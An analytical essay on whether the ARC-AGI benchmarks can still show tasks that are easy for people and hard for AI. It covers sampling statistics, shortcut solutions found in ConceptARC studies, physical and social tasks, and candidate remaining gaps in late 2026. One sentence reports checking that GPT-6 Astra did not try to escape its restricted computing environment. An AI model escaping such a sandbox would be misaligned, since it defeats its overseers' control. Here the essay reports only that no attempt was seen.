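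So the 2024 definition could be met, contrary to the charge that it never can be, because people could one day search for tasks that are easy for humans but hard for AI and find none. The Foundation has kept finding them so far. It released new tests in 2025 and 2026, and leading models did very badly on both at launch. Selecting tasks that models find hard doesn't undermine this evidence, because the question is whether people looking for such tasks can find them. But two successes are weak evidence about whether a third attempt will succeed, and models caught up faster on the second test than on the first.

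The Foundation could make its position much easier to check by saying in advance how long its designers will search for new tasks, and what share of ordinary people must solve a task for it to count as easy. Without such limits, the organisation that builds these tests also decides when to stop searching.

### Would ARC-AGI-4 still measure a human-easy gap?

The ARC Prize Foundation plans to aim its next test at invention. On its page about the series, it writes that "only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery", and gives "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI" as its design principle. The two statements use "humans" differently. The first covers things that only some people have done, such as inventing calculus, which was never easy for people in general.

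The Foundation could settle the matter by keeping its rule that at least two of about ten testers must finish a game. If one person in five can come up with a kind of invention, a task that requires it has a 62% chance of passing. If only one person in a thousand can, the chance is about 1 in 22,000. A test built under this rule could test only everyday invention.

Everyday invention is harder to grade than a puzzle because it has many right answers, but grading it is possible. In one of the *PotARCin* exercises, a model sees the examples in a grid puzzle and must invent a new before-and-after pair that follows the same rule. A program then applies the rule to the new "before" grid and checks whether the result matches the new "after" grid. Most people who understand a simple puzzle could presumably draw another example.

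If the Foundation drops the rule and asks for ideas that few people ever have, ARC-AGI-4 will still fit the 2026 wording about any skill a human can acquire, but it won't measure a gap on tasks that people find easy. Failing it would show roughly the same thing as failing Hassabis's Einstein test, that the machine falls short of exceptional people.

In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues wrote that machines capable of "paradigm-shifting innovation" remained "firmly within the realm of science fiction". Faisal reports that by December the organisers were crediting AI with working through open problems that somebody had formalised. Their examples included an OpenAI proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. The two statements are consistent, but critics could easily accuse the Foundation of moving the goalposts unless ARC-AGI-4 comes with results from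 ordinary people.

### What 55 games can prove

Even if the 55 semi-private games in ARC-AGI-3 were a random draw from all games of that kind, a system with a perfect score could still plausibly fail about 5% of such games. With a perfect score on n randomly drawn games, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is roughly 3/n.

The cost of ruling out failures rises quickly as the failures get rarer. The table is based on the assumptions that the Foundation again keeps 135 of every 414 candidate games and that a run costs about $340 per game, as GPT-6 Astra's best run did.

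| Failure rate to rule out | Games the machine must win without a loss | Candidate games to try on people | Cost of the machine's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | About 180 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 299 | About 920 | $100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | About 9,200 | $1 million |

Even the 5% figure is too low, because one studio made all the games. If 11 designers had made five games each, and a model that could win one of a designer's games could win all five, the 55 wins would count as only 11 independent ones, and the plausible failure rate would rise to about 24%.

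Choosing the best of several runs also weakens the result. If a system gets six independent chances at a perfect score, one for each level of reasoning effort, and has to succeed only once, the limit rises from about 5% to about 8%.

These calculations cover only games of the same kind. The Foundation accepts that limit. After testing Astra, it wrote that ARC-AGI-3 has a "tightly bounded scope and format" (ARC Prize). Success on one kind of puzzle can be a poor guide even to a closely related kind, as Chollet and colleagues found when they tried ARC-AGI-2 on systems that had done fairly well on ARC-AGI-1.

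| System, May 2025 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ARChitects' 2024 contest entry | 56.0% | 2.5% |
| OpenAI's o3, medium effort | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| icecuber's 2020 contest entry | 17.0% | 1.6% |

The same people made both tests, which use coloured grids, a few examples and the same rules for answering. Yet every score on the second test is below 5%, the level at which Chollet and colleagues begin to treat a result as meaningful. They designed the new puzzles partly to defeat such systems, so the drop exaggerates how badly the skill carried over. Even so, it shows that a score on one set of tasks guarantees little about the score on the next.

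The best reply is that a test can be evidence of something broader without being a representative sample of it. The Foundation argues that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to show precisely when models began to reason about unfamiliar problems, and that this ability later made AI coding tools commercially successful. A sudden rise in scores on a test that had barely moved for years does suggest that models have gained a new ability, but it doesn't show how many human-easy tasks that ability still doesn't cover.

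### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A model can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and her colleagues have raised this objection using ConceptARC, a collection of simple grid puzzles about ideas such as inside and outside, or same and different.

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked three models to solve 480 of these puzzles and to state the rule they had used. The models could run Python code, and they saw the grids either as numbers or as pictures. The team compared the results with people's answers from an earlier study. Members of the team also judged whether each rule captured the intended idea, fitted the examples in some unintended way, or was wrong.

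| Solver | Correct, from numbers | Correct, from pictures | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | 73% | 7% |
| o3 | 76% | 29% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 6% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 7% | 19% |

The last column covers the models' answers when they were given the puzzles as numbers. In one puzzle, the intended solution was to output only the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude instead used an unintended rule. It listed the values that appeared least often, sorted them by their code numbers and took the second smallest. This gave the right answer, but the code numbers are arbitrary labels, so the rule would have failed with a different choice of colours.

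The comparison with people is uncertain. The team could not classify the rules behind about 19% of people's correct answers, because the rules were missing or unclear. If all of these rules had been unintended or wrong, the figure for people would be 26%, almost the same as o3's. That is very unlikely, but the true difference could be much smaller than 20 points. People also worked from pictures, and nobody knows how often they would use number tricks if they saw numbers.

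When given the puzzles as pictures, o3 stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%. It sometimes understood a puzzle but failed to draw the answer, so accuracy can understate a model's ability as well as overstate it.

In the *PotARCin* study, Mitchell and two of these colleagues tried to test understanding more directly. For each puzzle, a model had to do five things:

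- write a Python program that carries out the rule
- judge whether five new pairs of grids follow it
- invent a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an "after" grid to a possible "before" grid

Five models from early 2026 solved between 63% and 89% of the ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five exercises on only 21% to 58% of them. On 50 new puzzles the team wrote by hand, the models passed all five exercises on 1% to 8%.

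Part of the drop is arithmetic, since a solver with an independent 90% chance of success on each exercise would pass all five only 59% of the time. Beger, Yi and Mitchell recognise this and compare the results with what independent successes would produce. They also found that models often contradicted their own rule even after writing a correct program for it, which arithmetic doesn't explain. However, each exercise began in a fresh conversation, so the model couldn't look back at its program, whereas a person would have remembered the rule.

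A bigger problem with the study as evidence about human-easy tasks is that most people would fail the combined test too, because they can't write a Python program. To check that people could solve the 50 new puzzles, the team showed each puzzle to two or three other team members and kept it if at least one of them solved it.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, found a simpler way to catch shortcuts. They generated 1,600 new puzzles based on the ConceptARC ideas, each with three examples and ten test grids. A trick that happens to work on one grid is unlikely to work on all ten. The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the individual grids right, but every model solved all ten grids in fewer than 24% of the puzzles.

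Neither simple explanation fits those figures. A model that either fully grasped or entirely missed each rule would have solved all ten grids for about 63% of the puzzles, while one whose successes were scattered at random would have done so for about 1%. The model probably found some rules that work only on some grids, and also made ordinary slips in drawing. Even a solver that knew every rule but made a slip on one grid in ten would get all ten right only 35% of the time.

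Mondorf and colleagues also looked at how the models represented the puzzles internally. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring an object, tended to cluster even when their rules and settings were very different. This suggests that the models had formed some stable abstractions, though the clusters reflected what happens to the objects more than ideas such as inside and outside.

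Familiarity with the format is another kind of shortcut. Gemini 3 Deep Think's use of ARC-AGI's colour names shows that it was trained on the format, but not that it was trained on any hidden puzzle. Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much such exposure helps or tell whether it was deliberate. Preliminary experiments by Beger and colleagues on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 suggested that models had become too closely fitted to the usual way of writing the grids as numbers.

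The evidence of shortcuts is weaker for the games. The agent Frieder describes had no learned strategy for exploring, and both it and GPT-6 Astra kept notes on the rules they worked out. Those notes look like the learning the designers wanted to test, although they may leave out much of what a model does. The Foundation let Astra run its own code and saw no evidence that the model had tried to break out of its restricted computing environment.

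Under the gap definition, it doesn't matter how a machine solves a task. A machine that relies on a fragile trick should fail some similar task that people find easy. Shortcuts are therefore a reason to keep searching for such tasks after a high score, and to test each rule on several new cases. They are a serious problem only for people who treat success on one test as proof that no such tasks remain.

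### Bodies, other people and long projects

The design choices that make the ARC-AGI tests fair also make them narrow. The games contain no language. The Foundation made them turn-based to test reasoning rather than reflexes, and designed each one so that people could finish it within about 20 minutes.

As a result, the games can't show whether a machine could catch a ball, notice that a friend is upset or keep a promise it made last month. Some have characters that pursue goals, such as patrolling guards, but the player can't talk to or persuade them. Gary Marcus expected AI to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, and a perfect score on the games gives him no reason to change his mind.

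The zero-gap wording covers tasks in general, so it includes physical tasks that are easy for most people, such as folding a shirt. Morris and colleagues, however, hold in their levels of AGI that physical tasks shouldn't count, because general intelligence concerns the mind. Their view is somewhat persuasive, since a paralysed person is no less intelligent for being unable to fold a shirt.

A fair test could separate the model's limits from the robot's by having a person and the model operate the same robot, with the same cameras and controls. If untrained people could fold a shirt that way and the model couldn't, the model would be the cause of the failure. If neither could, the cause would more likely be the robot.

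### What machines still failed in late 2026

Showing that a gap remains requires a task that ordinary people can do and the best available machine can't. Several tasks were candidates at the end of 2026, but each lacked something.

The newest evidence on simple puzzles comes from Mondorf and colleagues. The models they tested were weakest on counting, where the best model got 33% of the grids right, ordering (40%), and telling same from different (44%). Young children learn these skills. But Mondorf and colleagues chose models that anyone can download so that others could repeat the work, and most were small enough to run on a single computer. The gap definition concerns the best machine, and GPT-6.2 Astra might solve these puzzles easily.

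That same week, the site that published Faisal's report on the ARC Prize also reported that AI agents had run 15 real businesses for 77 hours and that all 15 had lost money. This is weak evidence that AI agents are worse than people at longer projects, because most untrained people probably wouldn't turn a profit in their first three days of running a company either.

| Candidate | Result | What is missing |
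|---|---|---|
| Counting, ordering and comparing in new grid puzzles | 33–44% for the best downloadable model (November 2026) | The leading commercial models |
| Using one grid rule in five ways | 1–8% on new puzzles (September 2026) | Results from ordinary people |
| Unfamiliar games, with only visible notes for memory | 81.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | People playing under the same restriction |
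| Solving grid puzzles from pictures | 29% for o3, 73% for people (2025) | Current models |
| Remembering a user's corrections later | Zero for GPT-5 (2025) | Current models |
| Running a business for three days | All 15 lost money (December 2026) | Beginners running the same businesses |

Solving puzzles from pictures is the best documented of these, because researchers gave the same puzzles to people and models and found a large difference. It is also among the oldest, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from under 10% to about 90% in a year. Somebody could repeat the experiment on a current model quite cheaply.

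A remaining gap seems most likely in physical and social tasks, which are missing from the table. The researchers who have done most to compare machines with ordinary people have worked almost entirely with coloured grids. If they stop finding gaps there, we will have learned a lot about grid tasks but little about physical and social ones. The natural next step would be to put the same effort into testing tasks such as folding shirts, maintaining friendships and keeping promises.
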